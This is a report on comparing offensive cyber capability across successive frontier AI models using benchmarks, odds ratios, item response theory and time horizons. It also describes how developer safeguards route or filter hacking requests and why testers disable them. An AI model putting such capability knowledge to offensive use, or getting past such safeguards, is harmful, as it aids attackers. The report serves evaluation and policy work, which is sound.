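# How Much Offensive Cyber Capability Separates Successive Frontier AI Models

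## What is being compared when one model is called better at hacking than the last?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to them for writing, programming and research, but the same models can also do a good part of a hacker's work. They find security flaws in code and write programs that exploit them, and the strongest can carry an attack through a simulated company network without human direction. In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested such models since 2023, observed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview doing work that would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

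Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since attached special safeguards to their strongest models. Whether these measures help depends on how much more an attacker can do with the newest model than with models already available. Restricting only the newest model achieves little if an older one is nearly as useful to attackers, but if the difference is large, the restriction may give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. How much time they get depends on the lag, which is the delay between a capability appearing in the leading closed model (one that people can reach only through its developer) and appearing in another model. That other model may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it.

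People disagree sharply about the size of the gain. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the argument over Mythos Preview. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of tests, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI found that people disagreed partly because they were comparing different things under the same name.

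### Four kinds of "new model"

A generation here means one step in a developer's sequence of models of the same class, such as Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.2*, an Anthropic product page, uses the word more broadly and presents Fable 5 as the start of the company's fifth generation. Successive Mythos models came out nine, twelve and about ten weeks apart. At that pace, a modest gain per generation can add up to a large one over a year, and a restriction on only the newest generation would lapse for each model after two or three months.

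A tier is a capability class within one developer's range at a given time. Anthropic offers Sonnet, Opus and Mythos models side by side, in rising order of capability. Its launch post of 9 June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, defines the Mythos class as the tier above Opus. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a similar split, with Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

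Because developers release models in tiers, the newest model is often not the strongest. Claude Sonnet 5 was Anthropic's newest model at the end of June 2026, but it did not advance the company's frontier, according to its *System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document of test results and risk judgements that a developer publishes with a model.) Opus 5 followed in July, and its *System Card* (2026) rates it no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was six weeks older. A lower-tier model can also outscore a higher-tier one. In the comparison Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on both of the cybersecurity tests listed, though it scored below Mythos 5.2. A rule covering "the newest model" would therefore often apply to different models than a rule covering "the top tier".

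The most famous jump of 2026 came with Mythos Preview, which had no predecessor in its tier, so people compared it with Opus 4.6. The difference they saw combines two months of progress with a move to a higher tier. OpenAI similarly compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in both version number and tier name.

A checkpoint is a version of a model that the developer saves during training, and two checkpoints can carry the same product name. AISI tested one checkpoint of Mythos Preview, then received a newer one, which completed a simulated attack that the older one had not. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that capability can jump notably without a new release. Differences between checkpoints also explain much of the dispute over GPT-5.5. Some of the published scores for Mythos Preview came from an early internal checkpoint that was close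 to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing participants received a much stronger version in April. Epoch AI thinks the sceptics weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the earlier version. Many of the tests in the early comparisons were also close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell the best models apart, and this added to the confusion.

The last kind of "new model" is the same model sold with different safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit misuse of a deployed model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable is for everyone, and Mythos, with some safeguards relaxed, is for vetted users. When Fable's filters flag a request as offensive cyber work, the older Opus 4.8 usually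 answers instead. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and published no cyber capability scores for it. Fable 5.2 works the same way. So if the filters worked, someone who asked Fable for an exploit in November usually got an answer from Opus 4.8, just as they would have in June, two generations earlier.

That reasoning has a gap, though, because Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for flaws, while the four capability tests in the system card all involve writing exploits. Fable 5.1 may well be ahead of Opus 4.8 at finding flaws alone, but those tests can't show whether it is.

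OpenAI's models also come in several configurations. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, describes variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. An early variant with the outer filters off rarely refused a set of hazardous biology requests, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. Such differences make comparison tables easy to misread. In the table Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, the cybersecurity figures in the Fable columns are for Mythos, and the figure in the GPT-6 Astra column is for GPT-6 Cyber.

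### The models and their dates

The models compared here came out over about a year. The developers' own documents give these dates for the main releases: Mythos Preview on 7 April (Anthropic's *System Card* for that model, 2026), GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), the latest Mythos on 9 November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

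| Date | Model | Developer | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed, Opus tier |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed, Opus tier |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, first of the Mythos tier |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed |
| By 9 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed, Opus tier |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed, one Mythos-tier model in two configurations |
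| Between April and September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed, Opus tier |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Closed, one Mythos-tier model in two configurations |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed, Astra tier |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed, one Mythos-tier model in two configurations |
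| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed, Astra tier |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight |
| 2026, before October | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open-weight |
| 23 October 2026 (weights on 4 November) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open-weight |

### What the tests ask a model to do

Hacking requires at least two skills. Vulnerability discovery is finding a security flaw that nobody knew about, and exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working attack. Some exploits only crash a program, while the most severe allow arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the target. A model can improve much more at one of these skills than at the other. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear advance in exploit development but found its advantage in discovery much harder to establish.

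Carrying out a whole attack on a network is a further skill, because it requires chaining dozens of steps across many machines. AISI says this work takes human experts hours, days or weeks. A model might write an excellent exploit and still fail partway through the attack.

The skill a test measures depends on what the model receives at the start. ExploitGym, a public benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley and several other institutions, gives the model the flawed code and an input that triggers the flaw, so the model only has to exploit it. Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test gives the model fully patched open-source software and a place to begin, but no clue about where a flaw might be, so the model has to find a flaw and then exploit it. A high ExploitGym score is therefore no evidence that a model can find flaws, while a high OSS-Fuzz score reflects a mix of finding and exploiting them.

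Many tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format from competitions among human security specialists. Each task is a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Grading is simple because the model either produces the text or doesn't. AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four levels of difficulty, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the expert level as work that typically needs ten or more years of human experience.

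Testers can also rank tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. They use this ranking to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour would succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert an hour. The result also depends on the token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may read and write on one attempt, and is therefore a measure of the computing used. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons, and up to 100 million in its longest exercises.

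Those longest exercises take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a whole multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. This is closer to real crime than a CTF task, but the range is still an easy target because the model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore would not say whether a model that finishes the range could beat a well-defended system.

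### Capability and uplift

Nearly all of these tests measure autonomous capability. Testers give the model a target and count what it achieves without human help. Policy, however, is mostly about offensive uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the best alternative already available. Anthropic used "uplift" in roughly this sense when it launched Fable 5, for assistance that malicious people "couldn't have received from other sources", and gave internet search engines as an example. For a model released in late 2026, the attacker's real alternative is surely an older closed model or an open-weight one rather than a search engine.

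Capability and uplift can vary independently. If a company publishes an open-weight model that equals a closed rival, the rival's test scores don't change, but its uplift falls to about zero. A model that can't finish an attack alone scores poorly on tests, but it gives a beginner real uplift if it gets them past the point where beginners usually give up. The same model might save an expert only a few hours.

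Measuring uplift directly requires human volunteers, and AISI lists human uplift studies as a separate method from CTF tasks and ranges. In an example from biology, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol than a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result measures uplift because it has a comparison group. AISI's headline cyber findings in the same publication have no such group and describe the tasks that models complete unaided.

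Developers' own thresholds also emphasize autonomy. Anthropic's framework has two levels of cyber risk. At the lower level, a model gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but still depends on people for large operations. At the upper level, it runs complete operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at the lower level but noted that it was getting closer to the upper one. On the same day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at the company's "Critical" level, which covers models that can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two announcements do not establish that Astra is more capable than Mythos 5.1, because the companies define their levels differently. Neither definition includes a comparison with what an attacker could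 do using another model.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A refusal and a failure look the same in a test score. If a tester ran Fable 5.1 on an exploit-writing task, the filters would hand the task to Opus 4.8, and the score would be almost no evidence of what the new model can do. Evaluators who want to measure a model's capability therefore switch the safeguards off. Anthropic did this for all the cyber capability results it published for Mythos 5.1. It argued that underlying capability matters most for assessing risk, and that such results reflect what people with access to Mythos for cybersecurity receive. They also show what an attacker would have after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights. Because models also learn to refuse during training, developers keep "helpful-only" versions with no safeguards.

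A score measured with safeguards off overstates what an ordinary customer can do with the filtered product. It may also understate what the model can do, because testers limit the token budget and often use simple supporting software. AISI says it does this deliberately in its time-horizon tests to keep results comparable over time. Comparing scores measured under different conditions is riskier than either bias. Anthropic warns that its safeguards-off results on one exploit benchmark may not be comparable with public leaderboard entries for models as sold.

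This complication mostly disappears with open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights runs them without the developer's monitoring, filters or account checks, so the safeguards-off score is close to the capability an attacker gets.

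## How can test scores be turned into a distance between two models?

The difference between two models' scores can be a poor measure of how far apart they are, even when both take the same test under the same conditions, because its size depends on the test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 6 percentage points higher in simulated network attacks (100% versus 94%), 32 points higher in long attack scenarios (59% versus 27%), and 1 point higher on evasion tasks (52% versus 51%).

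Some of that spread is real, because a model can improve more at one skill than at another, but some of it comes from the percentage scale itself. If a model already succeeds 94% of the time, its successor can gain at most 6 points, however much better it is. The scale can also understate gains at low success rates. A rise from 1% to 3% is a smaller gain in points than a rise from 50% to 60%, but it cuts the average number of attempts an attacker needs per success from about 100 to about 33.

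Researchers therefore also use the odds of success, the length of task a model can complete, and months of progress relative to a trend.

### Odds and item response theory

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate gives odds of 1, a 90% rate gives 9, and a 95% rate gives 19. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds, because the model fails half as often, while going from 50% to 55% multiplies them by only 1.2.

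The distance between two models can depend heavily on the unit. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gives results for three of its models on CyScenarioBench, the test behind the 27% and 59% above. Sonnet 5 completed 3.3% of the challenges, Opus 4.8 completed 24.4% and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%. In percentage points, Opus 4.8 is almost halfway between the other two. But its odds of completing a challenge are about 9.5 times Sonnet 5's, while Mythos 5's odds are only about 2.7 times Opus 4.8's.

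The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, builds its comparisons on odds. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. When it evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

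chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The formula gives the odds of success as e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, so the chance of success is 50% when the two are equal. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the gap between their abilities. One number therefore describes the gap on every task, easy or hard.

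Because neither the models' abilities nor the tasks' difficulties are known in advance, CAISI estimates both together by finding the values that best fit the table of results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, and solving it counts as evidence of high ability. This also lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

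CAISI reports ability on a scale where a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. It calls its scores Elo ratings, after the chess ratings that use the same convention. The gap between two models is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their odds ratio, so 100 points means about 1.8 times the odds and 200 points about 3.2 times. In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 rated 1260 and Opus 4.6 rated 999, each with a 95% interval of a little under 30 points either way. That gap of 261 points means about 4.5 times the odds. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 82% of the time, and on one that Opus 4.6 solves 5% of the time, about 19%.

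Those ratings cover five fields, including mathematics and natural science. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits a separate scale using only cyber tests, and the choice of scale changes which model GLM-5.2 matches. It matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on overall ability, but Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber ability.

The obvious weakness of this method is that it assumes each model has a single ability. In the same assessment, Mythos Preview clearly beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, but scored 65.6% against GPT-5.5's 70.5% on CTF tasks. Each CTF score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so that deficit may be due to chance. Still, a single ability number can't account for both a big lead on one test and no visible lead on the other. The fitted number is a compromise that depends on which tests go into it. The estimate is also less certain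 when it uses only one test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives that model a wider interval than the others because its rating is based on ExploitBench alone, with 41 tasks.

### A worked example: CyScenarioBench

CyScenarioBench is useful for a worked example because several developers report it and the best models are still well short of full marks. Its scenarios test whether a model can plan an attack with many dependent stages, choose between possible routes and recover from its own mistakes. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company works out what decisions attackers faced in real incidents and builds new environments around similar decisions. The environments include monitoring tools that react to the intruder and simulated employees with varying security awareness. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models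 can't memorise them.

Epoch AI describes the score as the share of runs that a model completes in full, with one attempt per run. Anthropic weights each challenge equally in the average. When it launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported scores of 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5.

Opus 4.8 has a success rate of 16.6% and a failure rate of 83.4%, so its odds of success are 0.166 / 0.834, or about 0.199. The odds for Mythos Preview are 0.292 / 0.708, or about 0.412, which is 2.07 times as high. On CAISI's scale, this step from the Opus tier to the Mythos tier is 400 × log10(2.07), or about 127 points. Mythos 5 has odds of about 0.580, which is 1.41 times those of Mythos Preview. The step between these two generations of the same tier is therefore about 59 points, a bit less than half as large.

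The same arithmetic works for the other published pairs:

| Step | Kind of step | Scores | Percentage points | Odds multiplied by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview | Tier | 16.6% to 29.2% | 12.6 | 2.07 | 127 |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | Generation | 29.2% to 36.7% | 7.5 | 1.41 | 59 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 (nine challenges) | Generation | 24.4% to 33.7% | 9.3 | 1.57 | 79 |
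| Opus 5 to Mythos 5 (nine challenges) | Tier | 33.7% to 47.0% | 13.3 | 1.74 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Version and tier name both change | 27% to 59% | 32 | 3.9 | 236 |

Anthropic's two generation steps multiplied the odds by about 1.4 and 1.6, and its two tier steps multiplied them by more. OpenAI's step was much larger than any of these, but it was not purely a generation step because the tier name also changed.

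Each of these figures comes from a single test, so it is not a general ability score like CAISI's. The figures also probably understate the gap that a full item response analysis of the same tasks would find, because averaging over tasks of different difficulty hides part of the gap. Suppose a test has two tasks, and a model solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. A successor with ten times the odds of solving each task would solve them 99% and 53% of the time, for an average of 76%. Converting the averages gives a gap of 198 points, but the true gap is 400. CAISI's method avoids this problem by working from individual tasks.

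The choice of tasks also affects scores. Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% in June but 24.4% a few weeks later in the Opus 5 system card, which used a subset of nine challenges. Mythos 5 rose from 36.7% to 47.0% for the same reason, so neither rise is evidence of progress. The distance between the two models changed less, from 186 points in June to 176 on the nine challenges, so odds seem fairly robust to an easier or harder selection. But with only nine challenges, a model that went from never solving one to always solving it would raise its average by 11 percentage points, more than the June step from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

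A real attacker can also try again. If every attempt by Opus 4.8 had an independent 16.6% chance, two attempts would succeed at least once about 30% of the time, slightly better than one attempt by Mythos Preview. In practice, failures cluster in the hardest scenarios, where a second attempt helps less, so this calculation overstates Opus 4.8's chances. Still, it shows why testers need to count attempts in the same way. Epoch AI's list of cyber tests includes some that score one attempt, one that allows eight, and a set of OpenAI ranges where one success in sixteen attempts counts as a pass. Under that last rule, a model with a 29.2% chance per attempt would pass over 99% of the time if its attempts were independent.

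### Months ahead of a trend

Combining many tests makes a comparison less dependent on any one of them. Epoch AI did this in June 2026 with the Cyber-ECI, a hacking version of its general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines about fifteen benchmarks into one score per model. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, but others include simulated networks, basic command-line exercises and one Microsoft test of purely defensive work.

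Epoch AI then converted the scores into months. The best models' scores have risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025, so Epoch AI found the date when the line reaches a new model's score and counted the months between the model's release and that date. The version of Mythos Preview released in April came out about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

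Both models came out in April, so the central estimates put them about four months of ordinary progress apart. The intervals overlap between three and five months, though, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger. Epoch AI is confident that Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but the index alone is too imprecise to measure how much better.

"Months ahead of trend" compares a model with the trend line at its release date, not with the previous model. A model on the trend line is zero months ahead, even though it may be three months better than a predecessor released three months earlier. If Opus 4.6 was on the line when it came out in February, then Mythos Preview, released two months later and 7 months ahead of trend, was about nine months of ordinary progress ahead of Opus 4.6.

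Months are convenient for policy because they can be compared directly with other delays, such as the four to seven months by which AISI found leading open-weight models trailing the closed frontier. But the number of months that a given score gap represents depends on the pace of progress. On the general ECI, Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, while models without this ability gained 6 points a year. The same 7-point lead therefore equals six months at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one.

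The June Cyber-ECI was published too early to include Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. For later models, the nearest guide is Anthropic's version of the general index, reported in the Mythos 5.1 system card in September. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, with 95% intervals of roughly 158 to 169 and 156 to 165, so the index barely distinguishes the two generations. Both scores were above the trend from before Mythos Preview by a similar margin. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upward once but had not made later progress faster. The index measures general capability, and hacking capability may have progressed differently. If it followed the same course, the nine-month jump in April was an exception, and the steps since then have been closer to the usual size.

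### Time horizons

Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from the models' own results, whereas a time horizon measures difficulty by how long the task takes an expert. METR, a non-profit that studies how long AI systems can work unaided, developed the time-horizon method for software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers fit a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

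In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied this method to hacking and made the link with item response theory explicit. The curve has the same shape as CAISI's, but it uses human time in place of difficulty and adds a parameter for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, because an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, which fall to even odds after two doublings. A model with the same slope and twice the horizon would have twice the odds on any given task, a difference of about 120 points on CAISI's scale. With a steeper slope, the same doubling of the horizon would correspond to more points.

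AISI has published two estimates of how fast hacking horizons grow. In November 2025, it estimated that they double about every eight months, and described that figure as an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

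The drop in AISI's estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 probably overstates how much progress sped up within a few months. AISI's November chart goes back to early 2023, while its February estimate begins with the first reasoning models, and the starting date makes a big difference. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon in that study doubled every 9.8 months when measured from 2019, but every 5.7 months when measured from 2024.

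If models of the same class come out three months apart and the horizon doubles every d months, each release should increase the horizon by a factor of 2^(3/d).

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in three months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 1.4 times | 4.3 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 1.6 times | 5.9 times |

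If the older model can handle tasks that take an expert two hours, its successor on the trend can handle tasks that take about 2.6 to 3.1 hours. A rule that restricts only the newest generation would withhold roughly that difference. Over a year of releases, the length of task that models can handle grows by a factor of three to six.

### How far to trust the horizons

Only growth rates can be compared reliably across studies. In mid-2025, Peters found that the best models solved six-minute tasks half the time. Lyptus Research put the same 50% horizon at about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released less than a year later. That thirtyfold rise is nearly five doublings, which would take about two years at Peters's rate of one doubling every five months. Much of the difference must therefore come from the tests. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledges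 that the first study gave models a single attempt, relied heavily on AI help for its time estimates, and took all its longer tasks from CTF competitions.

Peters and Lyptus Research found similar doubling times, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Peters went on to form Lyptus Research, according to the grant page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, so one person's approach shaped both studies. AISI's estimate is better corroboration because it comes from a separate team using separate tasks.

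A growth rate can also shift with the tasks used to measure it. When METR replaced part of its software test suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). AISI recalculated its estimate of 4.7 months leaving out one model at a time, and the results stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but it can't reveal a problem with the tasks, because all the models share them.

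AISI's long tasks are the weakest part of its estimate. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its suite, but it has only a few timings for these six tasks and otherwise relies on expert guesses. If those guesses are too high or too low, the measured horizons of the best models will be off in the same direction.

### When the best models stop failing

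Those six tasks have also become too easy for the best models. Even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The method estimates a horizon by finding the task length at which success drops off, so it needs failures. If a model never fails, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 hours fit the data about equally well. AISI therefore gives both models very large upper error bars. It can say that they beat the trend, but it has little evidence of by how much.

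Odds also fail at perfect scores, because a perfect score gives infinite odds and the ratio between two infinite odds is undefined. A perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence that a model nearly always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten of its attempts about one time in twenty. CAISI's approach reduces the problem by using harder tasks to separate the models, but it requires a supply of such tasks.

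A test can also saturate well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its flaws permit arbitrary code execution, which the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. A raw score of 52% is then 80% of the maximum, which gives odds of 4 to 1 rather than about 1.1 to 1. Epoch AI found that its results did not depend on the exact ceiling, as long as it was at least 50%. But someone who compared two raw scores by hand and overlooked the ceiling would make a large gap between strong models look small.

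Models are saturating tests quickly. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, from the Opus 5 system card because models had saturated it. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests built to stay hard for years now reach their ceiling within months. METR (2026) expects comparisons with humans in particular to stop being useful as models get very good, although these comparisons help testers generalise to new kinds of task.

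AISI's low token limit is partly a response to this. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons on the suite. But the limit affects the trend as well as the scores. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that for models of the past year the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. As of late October, AISI's blog listed no newer estimate of the doubling time for hacking, so its latest figure for the standard test was still February's 4.7 months, which predates the two models that broke the trend.

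Harder tests leave room for higher scores, but they can also leave models tied at zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, so their results don't show which was closer to succeeding. On the hardest level of FrontierCyber, Irregular's newer test on real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also tied at zero.

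## What do tests of single skills show about adjacent models?

The leading models of 2026 get similar scores on short security puzzles and on tests that only require crashing a program. Their scores differ far more on tests that require turning a known flaw into a working attack, though some adjacent models score nearly the same on those too.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and crash tests

AISI gives each model five runs with up to 50 million tokens on practitioner and expert tasks, the two harder of its four CTF levels. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

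The last increase in CTF scores seems to have been ordinary. AISI described the CTF results as "continued improvement" and used "significant improvement" only for the results of its simulated network attacks. GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos Preview, scored about the same as it did on CAISI's separate set of CTF tasks.

Public CTF tests no longer separate the leading models. Cybench has 40 tasks from four competitions, chosen partly because they were recent in 2024, and Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated by Mythos Preview. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, for the same reason. OpenAI's generous scoring had made its CTF set saturate sooner, because a task counted as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded.

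CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 historical flaws, but it has the same problem. For each one, the model reads a description and has to produce an input that crashes the program. Opus 4.6 scored 74%. According to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version OpenAI offers for authorised security work, scored 85.6%.

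Most of the apparent room for improvement in those scores is probably not real. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects that the highest achievable score is lower than this alone would imply. The instructions don't make clear that the model must trigger the described flaw and no other, so a model can crash the program and still fail. Anthropic reports that frontier models cause a crash of some kind at least 95% of the time.

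Two models with similar CyberGym scores can differ widely in skill. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by 4 points on CyberGym but by almost 14 points on ExploitGym, where crashing the target program isn't enough to pass.

### Exploit development

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both appeared in the spring of 2026. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It divides exploit development into 16 capabilities, grouped into five stages that run from reaching the flawed code to arbitrary code execution. Software checks each capability. A model that achieves arbitrary code execution gets all 16 points for that flaw.

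With occasional prompts to make good use of their time, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, The Decoder reported. Without the prompts, the averages were 9.55 and 4.30. The gap was much larger for the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, which Mythos Preview achieved on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the new tests, GPT-5.5's two successes depended on proprietary supporting software. When every model used the same software, only Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on any flaw.

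ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and a wide range of ordinary programs. It gives no credit for partial progress. The model must run its own code on the target and retrieve a secret piece of text, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw. With a two-hour limit per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. If successes through other flaws also count, the totals are 226 and 36, so the strict rule raises the ratio between the models from about six to about ten.

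The ratio is sensitive to small changes because Opus 4.6 had so few successes. Ten more under the strict rule would have lowered it from ten to six. But Opus 4.6's low success rate seems real. Anthropic reported that in an earlier experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

David Brumley, one of ExploitBench's makers, warned against extrapolating from its first results because they cover only one type of vulnerability (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*). Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview improved on all three kinds of target in ExploitGym, which partly addresses his concern.

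In their third test, SCONE-bench, models try to find and exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) and are scored by the simulated money they steal. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. But the updated test has only 12 exploits, and the gap arose largely because Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all of them. When a few contracts are especially valuable, scoring in dollars can produce a large gap between models that differ by only a few successful exploits.

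### The published steps side by side

The table gives scores for adjacent models on these tests and on three others described below. The odds column uses the raw scores.

| Models compared | Test | Scores | Odds multiplied by | Setting and source | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 | CyberGym | 81.8% and 83.8% | 1.2 | One attempt; Machine Heart | 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution only | 2 and 21 of 41 | 20 | Several attempts, different supporting software; Cheng and colleagues | May 2026 |
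| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | ExploitGym | 15 to 157 of 898 | 12 | Two-hour limit; Cheng and colleagues | May 2026 |
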